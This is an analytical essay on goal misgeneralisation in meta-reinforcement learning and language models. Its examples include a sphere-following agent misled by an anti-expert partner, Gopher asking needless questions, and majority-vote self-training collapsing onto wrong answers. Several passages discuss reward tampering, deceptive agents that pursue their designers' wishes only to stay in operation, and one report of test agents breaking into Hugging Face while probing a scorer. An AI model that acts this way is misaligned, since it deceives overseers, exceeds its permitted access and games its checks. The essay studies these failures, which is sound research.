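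Suppose a bandit has two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that never pays. The rule "repeat your last choice if it paid, otherwise switch" earns 99.5 on average over 100 pulls, the most any strategy can earn. An agent that calculated probabilities and searched through every possible plan would make the same choices after the first pull, so we could not tell the two apart by their scores.

Defenders of the stronger interpretation reply that harder problems require more than a crude rule. When arms give rewards at random, a good strategy has to track how often each arm has given one, and the networks' internal activity seems to contain summaries of this kind. Duan and colleagues' network did about as well on ten arms as a classical strategy that depends on such counts, which is a reason to doubt that it used a crude rule. But a network can keep good counts and use a fixed formula to turn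 them into actions, without considering any plans.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". A network that scores each of ten arms and picks the highest could satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' definition, though few people would find such a search alarming. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists, and that it is hard to decide whether a given model is one because neural networks are difficult to interpret.

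They do offer an argument that training on many tasks favours search. Let $P$ be the optimisation effort available in training, $N$ the number of tasks that each need a completely different policy, and $x$ the effort that the model makes for itself on the task it faces. If producing a model that can do this costs $f(x)$, the rest of the training effort is shared among the tasks, and the best choice is

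$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$, so $x$ can be at most 10. The best $x$ is then $N/2$, up to that limit. With two tasks, the model should do one unit of work itself; with ten, five units; and with twenty or more, as much as it can. As the number of tasks grows, preparing a separate policy for each becomes impractical, so training develops a general ability to find a policy instead.

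Meta-RL trains one network on many tasks, as this argument assumes, but the model's $N$ counts only tasks that have nothing in common, and most meta-training tasks are closely related. One strategy can work for a million ten-armed bandits, and the half-cheetah agent had to recognise only two wirings. The argument is stronger for a network that has to play unfamiliar board games, because a rule that wins at one game may be useless in another. Hubinger and colleagues themselves describe their model as a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

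Abram Demski distinguishes mesa-search from mesa-control. A system that searches compares possible actions or plans, while a controller may steer the world towards a particular state just by responding to its inputs, as a thermostat does. Najarro and Risi's walking robot and the agent that pushes back against an unknown force could both be controllers. A controller can pursue a reward correlate, so the failures in CoinRun and the mazes do not require search.

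Search would matter more when an agent has new options. Given paint, a controller that has learned to walk towards yellow objects will keep walking towards them, but an agent that searches for ways to reach yellow objects might discover that it can paint things yellow, even if no training task contained paint. The two could behave identically in ordinary mazes, in which case nobody could tell them apart until paint was available.

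Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Reward changes a network's weights, which strengthens the computations that led to it. Those computations may be about reaching a coin or a corner and have nothing to do with reward. This argument applies particularly well to reward-free meta-RL, because the agent never receives reward as an input.

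The objection is weaker for an agent that plans by predicting reward. If a network estimates the reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the highest estimate, predicted reward is literally its target. Without a reward signal at deployment, the agent would have to base those estimates on whatever it could still observe, and a lamp that no longer marked the best arm would mislead it as easily as it would mislead an agent that follows a fixed rule.

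## When reward is visible and the agent follows another signal

Showing an agent its reward protects it from misleading signals only if it has learned to check those signals against the reward. Researchers at DeepMind found that an agent that could see its own reward still followed a misleading partner despite repeated penalties.

### Learning the order of the spheres

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) introduced the agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. They built a simulated world with uneven ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. A player has to visit the spheres in a cyclic order, which the environment draws at random at the start of each episode and does not reveal. The first sphere the player enters always earns +1. After that, each sphere in the correct order earns +1 and each sphere out of order earns −1. After a mistake,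 the player continues as if the sphere it has just entered were its first. The reverse order also counts as correct, so a random guess at the order of $n$ spheres is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

In training, the agent's partner was a scripted bot that knew the correct order and followed it. The agent's reward depended only on the spheres it entered itself. Following the partner earned nothing directly, but it led the agent to the right spheres, which makes the partner's behaviour a reward correlate. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that the partner matters only because the agent can't see everything that determines its reward. In this task, the agent can't see which sphere comes next.

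The agent is a recurrent network whose inputs include its own past reward, a design inspired by RL² and similar work. Its weights stay fixed at test time, so it has to learn each new order in its memory. To encourage this, the researchers made the partner vanish and reappear at random moments during an episode, so that the agent gained by remembering what it had seen. They also added an auxiliary loss, a training target separate from reward, which made the network predict the partner's position relative to the agent. Agents that lacked any one of the partner, the memory or the auxiliary loss failed to score. The agent without a partner learned to stay away from the spheres.

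To measure how much an agent gets from its partner, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its scores with the partner present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), present for the first half of the episode ($A_{\text{half}}$) and absent ($A_{\text{solo}}$). With $E$ as the partner's own score, the measure is

$$\text{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

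An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores $E$, $E/2$ and 0 in the three conditions, so its CT is 0.75. Perfect memory raises this to 1. An agent that scores the same alone as in the other two conditions has a CT of 0.

In a small, flat world with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow its partner, then approached 1 as it learned to remember the order. Later CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score continued to rise. By then the agent was finding the order by trying out spheres, and it then completed the cycle more efficiently than its partner. It presumably used its reward input to tell which guesses were right, so a network of this design can learn to use reward as evidence.

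The agent in the later tests never reached that stage. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that could imitate, so they made the worlds larger, rougher and more cluttered whenever CT rose above a threshold. This held CT between 0.75 and 0.85 and kept the partner useful. The resulting agent could follow a human player as well as a bot and keep repeating a route long after its partner had left, but it could not solve the task alone.

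### Following a partner that is wrong

Shah and colleagues paired this agent with new partners in worlds 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres. One partner acted at random. Another, the "anti-expert", always moved on to a sphere that was out of order. The partners no longer vanished during the episode, and the researchers ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. The agent continued to follow its partner. An agent that does nothing or acts randomly usually earns 0 or 1 in this task, but this agent earned far less with the anti-expert.

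An agent that follows the anti-expert through 20 spheres earns one point and then takes 19 penalties, for a total of −18. But it could work out the correct cycle from the penalties. Suppose the anti-expert leads it through spheres A, B, C and D. The three penalties mean that A and B are not neighbours in the cycle, and neither are B and C or C and D. So B must lie between D and E, and C between A and E, which leaves only the cycle A, D, B, E, C. An agent that worked this out at its fourth sphere could collect a point from each of the next 16 and finish with 14.

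Shah and colleagues classify the result as goal misgeneralisation because the agent navigated the obstacles as well as ever with the anti-expert. When they instead flipped its observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of skill. In a short public account, DeepMind (2022) describes the unintended goal as "follow the red agent", after the partner's colour in the animation.

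Shah and colleagues found this failure in an agent that others had trained for a different purpose. A follow-up post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, notes that the failure appeared without any effort to produce it. But the experiment with apples, shields and monsters took a good deal of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. The anti-expert result is therefore better evidence that the failure can arise in ordinary research, though it involves only one agent and someone had to write an anti-expert to reveal the problem.

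Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen something similar. In one episode, the partner demonstrated a wrong route for the first half and then disappeared, and the agent kept following that route from memory although its reward input showed the penalties. This is closer to what Leike describes than the maze experiment was, because the maze agent had no memory. Here the inner loop worked as intended, because it picked up a route from the partner, stored it and acted on it later.

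This agent may have lacked a skill as well as the right goal. It had never learned to find the order by trial and error, so it might not have known what to do even if it had distrusted the anti-expert. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation only if a little tuning would have enabled the agent to do the intended task. Another episode, from the original tests, is harder to explain as a lack of skill. The partner walked the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent kept following its partner. By then the agent had seen the correct order and collected points for it. In other tests it could reproduce such an order after its partner had gone, so here it needed only to continue on the correct route. However, Bhoopchand and colleagues show this for a single episode, and an average over many would be more convincing.

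### Why the agent could ignore its reward

In training, the partner always demonstrated a correct order. Let $\sigma$ be the hidden order, $d$ the order that the partner has demonstrated and $v_{1:t}$ the spheres that the agent has entered up to time $t$. Once the partner has completed a round, $d$ determines which visits are correct, so the agent could predict every reward $r$ from $d$ and $v$. In the notation of information theory,

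$$I(\sigma;\,r_{1:t}\mid d,\,v_{1:t})=0.$$

An agent that knows $d$ and $v$ therefore learns nothing more about the order from its rewards. A policy that checks the partner against the rewards earns the same return as one that ignores the rewards, so the outer loop does not favor checking. For the same reason, the partner is irrelevant to an agent that can see which sphere comes next.

Reward was not entirely redundant, because it was the best evidence the agent had when the partner was absent and had not yet shown the order. The agent eventually learned to use reward in the small world but not in the harder ones, probably because experimenting was difficult there and waiting for the partner was usually good enough.

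A calculation with made-up numbers shows what a well-calibrated agent would do. Suppose that it is 99% sure its partner is right. A penalty occurs with probability 0.01 if the partner is right, for instance because the agent brushes against the wrong sphere on its way, and with probability 0.9 if the partner is wrong. After one penalty, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{penalty})=\frac{0.99\times0.01}{0.99\times0.01+0.01\times0.9}\approx0.52.$$

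A second penalty lowers this to about 1%. Each penalty divides the odds that the partner is right by 90, so an agent that starts out more confident needs only a few more:

| Initial belief that the partner is right | After 1 penalty | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52% | 1.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.1% | 55% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.2% | 58% | 1.5% |
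| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that its partner was misleading would change its mind after four penalties. Only an agent that starts out 100% certain that its partner is not misleading never would, because multiplying a probability of zero by any finite factor leaves it at zero. It would blame every penalty on its own clumsiness. Bayes' rule gives a definite but wrong answer here, whereas it left the belief undefined in the two-armed bandit.

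The network may not calculate probabilities at all. It could have learned no connection between penalties and the decision to follow, which would produce the same behavior as a prior of 100%. Both explanations fit an agent that saw no misleading partners in training. The table does rule out an agent that weighed its rewards sensibly but had strong and reasonable trust in its partner, because such an agent would have lost that trust during an episode with the anti-expert.

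Bhoopchand and colleagues looked inside the agent's network for individual neurons whose activity had an obvious meaning. They found one that indicated whether the partner was present and another that was active while the agent was inside a sphere. The sphere neuron's activity did not depend on whether the visit had earned a point. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), the journal version of their work, adds that the partner's presence does not explain this neuron's activity either. This is consistent with an agent that tracks its progress around a route without checking whether the route earns reward. But other parts of the network may still respond to reward. The researchers picked this neuron because its activity varied strikingly during an episode, and they did not test every neuron for information about reward.

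Both versions of the paper describe the agent's continued following of bad demonstrations as "unsurprising since the agent has only encountered near-perfect experts in training". The "near" refers to the partner's movements, which were not always the most efficient, since it never demonstrated a wrong order. The failure was predictable from the training data alone, so there is no need to explain it by a mysterious drive to imitate. Bhoopchand and colleagues had supplied a correct reward function and a reward input, but they still did not expect the agent to respond to losing points. If that is the normal expectation, a reward input does not protect an agent unless its training includes cases in which the reward and the other signals disagree.

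### When the reading becomes the goal

An agent that learns to rely on its reward input may fail in the opposite way. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. It writes the reward function as $R(S_t;\Theta^R)$, where $S_t$ is the state. The parameter $\Theta^R$ has an intended value, $\Theta^R_*$, and an implemented value, $\Theta^R_t$, which the agent may be able to change.

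In the survey's example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area and leave rocks alone. Each diamond earns a point and each rock loses one, but the agent can switch these values between −1 and +1 by standing on certain tiles. If there are two diamonds and ten rocks, an agent that leaves the values unchanged can earn 2 points. An agent that first changes the value of rocks can push everything into the goal area and observe a reward of 12, while its intended reward is −8. Researchers call this reward tampering. The agent has a reason to change the value of rocks if its goal is a high observed reward, but not if its goal is to gather diamonds.

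Safety researchers have used an analogy with human evolution to discuss whether showing an agent its reward during training makes this goal more likely. Natural selection could not easily make people care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. If everyone had had a small light in the corner of their vision that lit up whenever they did something that increased the number or fitness of their descendants, they would probably have become better at judging which choices were promising. They might also have come to want the light to be on, and later discovered that they could interfere with the physical process that controlled it.

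The analogy is imperfect. Whether an action increases a person's fitness depends on what they do afterwards, so a light that responded immediately would have to predict a lifetime of choices. In reinforcement learning, the light would only have to show the reward that the environment already supplies for training, but that reward may arrive late. In a game like Go, every reward before the last move is zero, and a reward shown after the game ends can't guide play in that game. One suggestion was to join several games into one long episode, so that the agent can see the results of earlier games while playing later ones. RL² does this with its trials, which suggests that standard meta-RL agents are a good place to look for agents that pursue the light.

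Evan Hubinger proposed a test called "reward side-channels" in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019). Researchers would train an agent that observes its reward from the previous step, then alter the observed reward at test time and measure whether the agent continues to optimise the original reward or switches to the altered one. They would compare it with an agent that never sees its reward and with one that sees in advance what reward each available action would bring. Hubinger recommends a network with memory, so that the agent can add up its rewards over several steps if it needs to. Researchers could also add noise to the observed reward or pass it through a random neural network first.

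The test addresses a distinction from "Risks from Learned Optimization". In internalisation, training writes the goal into the agent's own parameters. In modelling, the agent forms a picture of the world that includes the thing its designers care about, and training makes its objective refer to that part of the picture. In reply to a question about the post, Hubinger described what he would expect to see:

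| Type of agent | Original reward after the change | Altered reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pure internalisation | Optimises it well, or fails at both | Does not optimise it |
| Pure modelling | Does not optimise it | Optimises it well |

He regards modelling as the more interesting result, but it could be good or bad news. He calls an agent corrigible if it refers to its designers' wishes because training has made them its objective, and deceptive if it pursues those wishes only so that its designers keep it in operation. Both kinds of agent should follow the altered reading, so the test would not tell them apart.

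The agent with the spheres suggests a further problem. Suppose that researchers ran Hubinger's test on it with a reliable partner and an inverted reading, which showed +1 for wrong spheres and −1 for right ones. The agent would presumably keep following its partner and earn a high score by the original reward function. According to the table, this would count as internalisation, and an observer might conclude that the agent had adopted the intended goal. To find out, one would have to vary the partner and the reading separately:

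| Partner | Reading | Agent that follows the partner | Agent that follows the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Right order | Right order |
| Wrong | True | Wrong order | Right order, after some penalties |
| Right | Inverted | Right order | Wrong order |
| Wrong | Inverted | Wrong order | Wrong order |

Shah and colleagues tested the second row, and Hubinger's proposal corresponds to the third. Neither is enough alone, because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

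An agent that follows the inverted reading may not have the reading as its goal. It can treat the reading, like the lamp in the bandit, as evidence or as a target, and a falsified reading would also mislead an agent that wanted only to visit the spheres correctly. A button that fixes the reading at +1 would distinguish the two cases, because only an agent that wants a high reading would press it. Hubinger notes that most of the experiments he lists are not really about tampering. In this one, the agent never faces that choice because the researchers change the reading.

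Whether anyone has carried out the full proposal is unclear. A design that resembles part of it appears in *Reward as Observation* (2026), where the policy sees nothing except its most recent rewards and actions:

$$O^{\text{rwd}}=\{(r_{t-k},\,a_{t-k})\}_{k=0}^{K-1}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of past steps included in the policy's input. The purpose is to transfer skills between robots or worlds with different sensors. If rewards and actions have the same form in both, a policy that takes only these as input can move from one to the other without modification. It works like the children's game in which a player searches for a hidden object while others call out "warmer" or "colder", so it needs a dense reward that changes as the agent gets closer. A reward that stayed at zero until the end would give the policy almost no information about which actions to take.

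Unlike the agent with the spheres, such a policy can't follow a misleading partner, because it doesn't see one. It depends entirely on the accuracy of the reading. If researchers inverted the reading, the policy would presumably move away from its target as steadily as it had moved towards it. That experiment would show that the policy needs an accurate reading, but it wouldn't answer Hubinger's question of how an agent chooses when it has both a reading and something else to follow.

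### What withholding reward changes

The effect of removing the reward input at test time depends on how the agent has learned to use it. The agent that followed the anti-expert should change very little, since it was already acting as if the input weren't there. An agent that had learned to check its partner against its reward could no longer do so, and an anti-expert could mislead it too. An agent whose goal was a high reading would lose its only direct measure of success, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It might fall back on some correlate of the reading, or look for a way to restore the reading.

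Withholding the reward input throughout training, by contrast, affects which goals the agent can learn. One reader of Hubinger's post suggested that an agent without direct access to its rewards seems less likely to become a "reward-maximizer", an agent that pursues reward itself. This is plausible because training is unlikely to make an agent value a signal it has never observed, although an agent that understood its training well enough might infer that a reward existed.

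Withholding the reward reading doesn't stop an agent from tampering with whatever signal it uses instead. A robot chef that never saw a score might learn that an empty plate at the end of a meal goes with a good dinner. If it treated the empty plate as its goal, it could scrape the leftovers into the bin. The customer would be no better off than with a robot that had falsified its score, and might take longer to notice the problem.

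Withholding reward does not create the underlying problem either, since the agent with the spheres had a working reward input and still failed to use it to check the partner it followed. Removing the input makes that check impossible. This matters most for designers who would otherwise have trained the agent to make the check. They can still show a reward-free agent bad partners in training, but it will have to recognise them by something other than the points it loses.

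Researchers could test this directly with fairly little effort. They could train two copies of the agent, one with the reward input and one without, on the same worlds and with the same reliable partner, and then pair each with the anti-expert. If both copies lost the same number of points, the reward input gave no protection. If the copy with the input lost fewer, the redundancy argument would need revising, because the agent would have learned to use its reward as a check even though it never needed one during training.

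## Language models that infer their task without a reward

Like the agent without a reward input, most deployed language models receive no reward while in use. Developers fine-tune them by reinforcement learning, scoring their answers with human ratings or automatic checks. Without these scores after deployment, a model has to infer from the prompt what would count as a good answer.

### A prompt as a new task

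Leike's *What is inner alignment?* treats a few-shot prompt, which gives a model worked examples before a new case, as an inner reinforcement-learning problem together with a few inner episodes. Suppose a prompt contains five customer emails, each followed by the name of a department, and then a sixth email with no department. As in RL², the weights stay fixed, and the model stores what it infers about the task in its activations. If developers had earlier fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning to follow such prompts better, that fine-tuning was the outer loop, and the model is now adapting without reward.

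The five examples are the only evidence of the goal. They might fit a rule that sends complaints to one department and orders to another, but they might also fit a rule that sorts emails by the customer's country. A model that picks the wrong rule could apply it flawlessly, which would be inner misalignment in Leike's sense. He expects such failures to be most surprising in settings like this one, where people don't think of the task as reinforcement learning and so don't ask what reward function the model might have inferred.

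The mapping fits fine-tuning better than it fits the model as a whole. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and this pretraining uses no reward. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up tasks from examples in its prompt after pretraining alone. So part of how a model interprets prompts comes from regularities in text rather than from reward.

The worked examples also differ from inner episodes in that the model can't use them to try something and see what happens. They are someone else's finished answers, closer to the expert demonstrations that some robots learn to imitate.

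The mapping is even looser for instructions, because they can state the goal outright. "Translate this letter into French" leaves little to infer, but with "Make this report shorter" the model must infer that the figures have to stay correct. In Leike's board-game example, the model might misread the goal if people invent a game and describe it in an unfamiliar way, perhaps in a different language.

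### Ten examples with two unknowns

Shah and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2022. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each one, a user asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as $j+o-6$, and the computer asks for the unknown values in turn before giving the answer.

Gopher asked the right questions and then answered when a new expression had one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. When a user asked for the value of $6+2$, Gopher replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user typed 6. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once Gopher knew all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

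The examples could not have ruled this goal out. Let $g_1$ be the rule "ask for every unknown, then answer", and let $g_2$ be the same rule with the addition "but always ask at least one question". For the ten example dialogues $d_1,\dots,d_{10}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(g_1\mid d_{1:10})}{P(g_2\mid d_{1:10})}=\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{P(d_i\mid g_1)}{P(d_i\mid g_2)}=\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)},$$

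because both rules produce the same dialogue whenever there are two unknowns. A hundred more examples of the same sort would not have helped, while a single one without unknowns would have settled the matter. The written instruction did favour $g_1$, but Gopher evidently gave it too little weight.

The test fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation well because Gopher could add 6 and 2, as it did one turn later. It is weaker evidence for Leike's case because Shah and colleagues present it as few-shot learning without reinforcement learning, so no reward had taught Gopher how to interpret examples. The result also comes from one prompt and one model, and developers have since trained their models far more heavily to follow instructions.

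### Learning a game over several attempts

Gopher had one chance to infer its task correctly. In cross-episode meta-RL, a language model attempts the same task several times, with the transcripts of earlier attempts in its context, the text it can refer back to. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained open Qwen3 models this way in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. Their method, ORBIT, is similar to RL² but uses a pretrained language model instead of a new recurrent network.

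The five training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack. Each has something for the player to find out, such as the position of the mines or the opponent's habits. A trial consisted of three episodes of the same game. The outer loop used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here each attempt was a whole trial, scored by the number of episodes the model won. If four trials score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1, so the update makes the choices in the trial that scored 2 more likely and those in the trial that scored 0 less likely. As in RL², scoring the whole trial encourages early exploration.

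Lin and colleagues then tested the models on two games that were not part of this training. In the maze game, the model sees only the four neighbouring cells and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6, out of 120 possible codes. After each guess, it learns how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. The table gives the success rates in the third episode for the model with 8 billion parameters. The middle column shows the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games, with rewards for single episodes.

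| Game | Before training | Single-episode training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

ORBIT's success rate rose from one episode to the next in both games, so the model was using what it had learned in earlier attempts. Its advantage over single-episode training was clearest in Mastermind. In the maze, either kind of reinforcement learning produced much of the gain. After a failed first attempt, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new cells in its second, compared with 4.11 for the single-episode model and 1.64 for the untrained one.

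The 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these two games. Increasing model size helped most in the third episode and little in the first, where the largest model did slightly worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that it spent more of its early moves exploring. To compare sizes, they used the checkpoint that did best in the third episode of the test games, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh games. The games were not used in meta-training, but Qwen3's pretraining text very likely included the rules of Mastermind and plenty of maze puzzles.

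Whether this counts as adaptation without reward depends on what the model sees. The paper's formal description includes the reward in the agent's history, but the prompts it prints contain only feedback in words and symbols, with no numerical reward. The model sees a congratulatory message when it reaches the end of the maze, and three black pegs in Mastermind mean that it has found the code. These signals correlate perfectly with reward, because the game produces them exactly when the model has won. The prompts also state the goal of each game, so the model has to infer only the map or the code. ORBIT's success therefore shows little about whether the model would infer a goal correctly.

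Researchers could test that by reversing the meaning of the pegs in the Mastermind instructions, so that white marks a digit in the right place and black a digit in the wrong one. A model that relied on the usual meaning would move steadily away from the code over its three episodes and would mistake three black pegs for a win. Lin and colleagues report no test with misleading or unfamiliar feedback.

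Outside such games, it can be hard to tell what an agent treats as success. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked, but this does not show what reward, if any, they represented.

### A majority vote in place of reward

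If a network has learned which signals to follow, researchers can only infer those signals from its behaviour. In another group of methods, engineers choose the reward correlate explicitly. The model computes a reward from its own answers to unlabelled questions, then updates its weights to increase that reward. Nobody has meta-trained the model to adapt in this way. Because researchers have the correct answers and can withhold them from the model, they can measure where the correlate diverges from correctness.

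*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote to label questions. For each question, the model samples 64 answers, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64, with a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the label and 0 for the rest. The method trains on the test questions themselves, as an agent adapting to a new task would, but without their solutions.

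The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to the model's score when Zuo and colleagues trained it on those questions with the true answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of these gains may have little to do with the vote. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. In another study in the survey, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, which suggests it had seen many of them before. Results from other model families are therefore more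 informative. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

When training on AIME began, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. This happened often because the model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of them on average.

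The 92% figure makes the method look better than it is, though. All rewards are correct when the majority is right, so 92% overall implies that about 87% are correct when the majority is wrong. On those questions, every rewarded answer was wrong, and any right answer received 0 and became less probable.

For a single question, this kind of training can only make the model's most common answer more common. Suppose 40% of its answers are the same wrong one, 20% are right, and the other 40% are scattered. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer.

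| Round | Average reward (share of the popular wrong answer) | Accuracy (share of the right answer) | Rewards that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| 2 | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% | 11% |

The model's reward doubles while its accuracy falls to a quarter of what it was. If the popular answer had been right, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy from 40% to 84%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result that training on the vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and so gets a larger share of the next vote.

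### How wrong votes can cancel out

Entrenchment cannot fully explain TTRL's results. After training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than the majority vote of 64 answers had been before, so the model must have improved on some questions where that vote had been wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions. Each training step combines the contributions of all the questions into one update to the shared weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and they estimated that the combined update would still make right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

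They compare the update based on votes, $G_{\text{mv}}$, with the one that the true answers would have produced, $G_{\text{gold}}$:

$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_{\perp}.$$

$\beta$ measures how much of the correct step is missing, which only slows learning. $E_{\perp}$ is the part of the update at right angles to the correct one, which sends the model in a different direction. Its size depends on whether the errors from different questions line up. Suppose 100 questions each push the weights by 1 in the same useful direction, and 30 wrong votes each add an error of size 3. The errors add up to about $3\sqrt{30}\approx16$ if their directions are unrelated, but to 90 if they all point the same way, which is nearly as large as the useful push of 100.

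In large batches, the size of $E_{\perp}$ relative to the correct update approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct contributions, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each set lines up across questions. If $\rho_e$ is zero, the misdirection vanishes however often the vote is wrong. If it is positive, a larger batch can't remove it.

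Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different rewards. The last column estimates the cosine between the average update under each reward and the average update under the correct reward. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means training would move the model away from correct answers. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

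| Reward | Wrong rewards | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True reward, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True reward, 20% flipped by answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True reward, 30% flipped by answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Length of the answer | – | −0.415 |

Flipping rewards by length means withholding reward from the longest correct answers and giving it to the shortest wrong ones. Random errors did almost no harm to the update, but the same number of errors ruined it when they followed a common rule. The vote's errors acted like random ones on all five models that Wilson and colleagues examined, because each model's mistakes were mostly specific to the question.

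These measurements apply to single steps, and training on true answers still led to higher accuracy after 20 steps. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. When training used votes, the gap between the reward the model received and its actual accuracy widened from 9 to 15 points. The errors from successive steps were also slightly more aligned than chance would predict, so they may accumulate in longer runs. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model and did not analyse training beyond about 20 steps.

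Their account predicts problems when one misconception affects a model's answers to many questions. Suppose a model wrongly treats a certain drug as safe in pregnancy, and its training includes hundreds of questions that depend on this. The wrong votes would all favor the same error, and training would reinforce it. The experiments don't include such a case, but flipping rewards by length imitates it.

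### Rewarding confidence

Other methods do without the vote and reward the model for being sure of itself. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several. One of them rewards an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by

$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at each step, a measure of how undecided it is about the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model hesitates equally between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If it favours one of them by 90% to 10%, the entropy is 0.33 and the reward is higher, whichever token is right. The other formulas use the probability of the whole answer, or how far the predictions are from uniform, but none of them refers to the correct answer.

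In Wilson and colleagues' terms, a preference for confident answers is the same for every question, so the errors it causes point in the same direction. They tested INTUITOR, a method that rewards confidence, after adjusting it for answer length. Its updates had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with the correct updates on Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. The Llama models were instruction-tuned and most of the Qwen models were not, so it is unclear whether the model family or the instruction tuning was responsible.

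He and colleagues conclude that votes and confidence rewards both sharpen the model's initial preferences. This helps if the model's confident answers tend to be right and does damage if they tend to be wrong. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method of this type, and the timing of the fall depended more on the initial model than on engineering choices.

### What collapse looks like

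*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows that a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward, which rewards answers that match the model's most common answer. By training step 846, it answered different problems with 0. One question was how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer. All of its attempts ended in 0, so each received the full reward.

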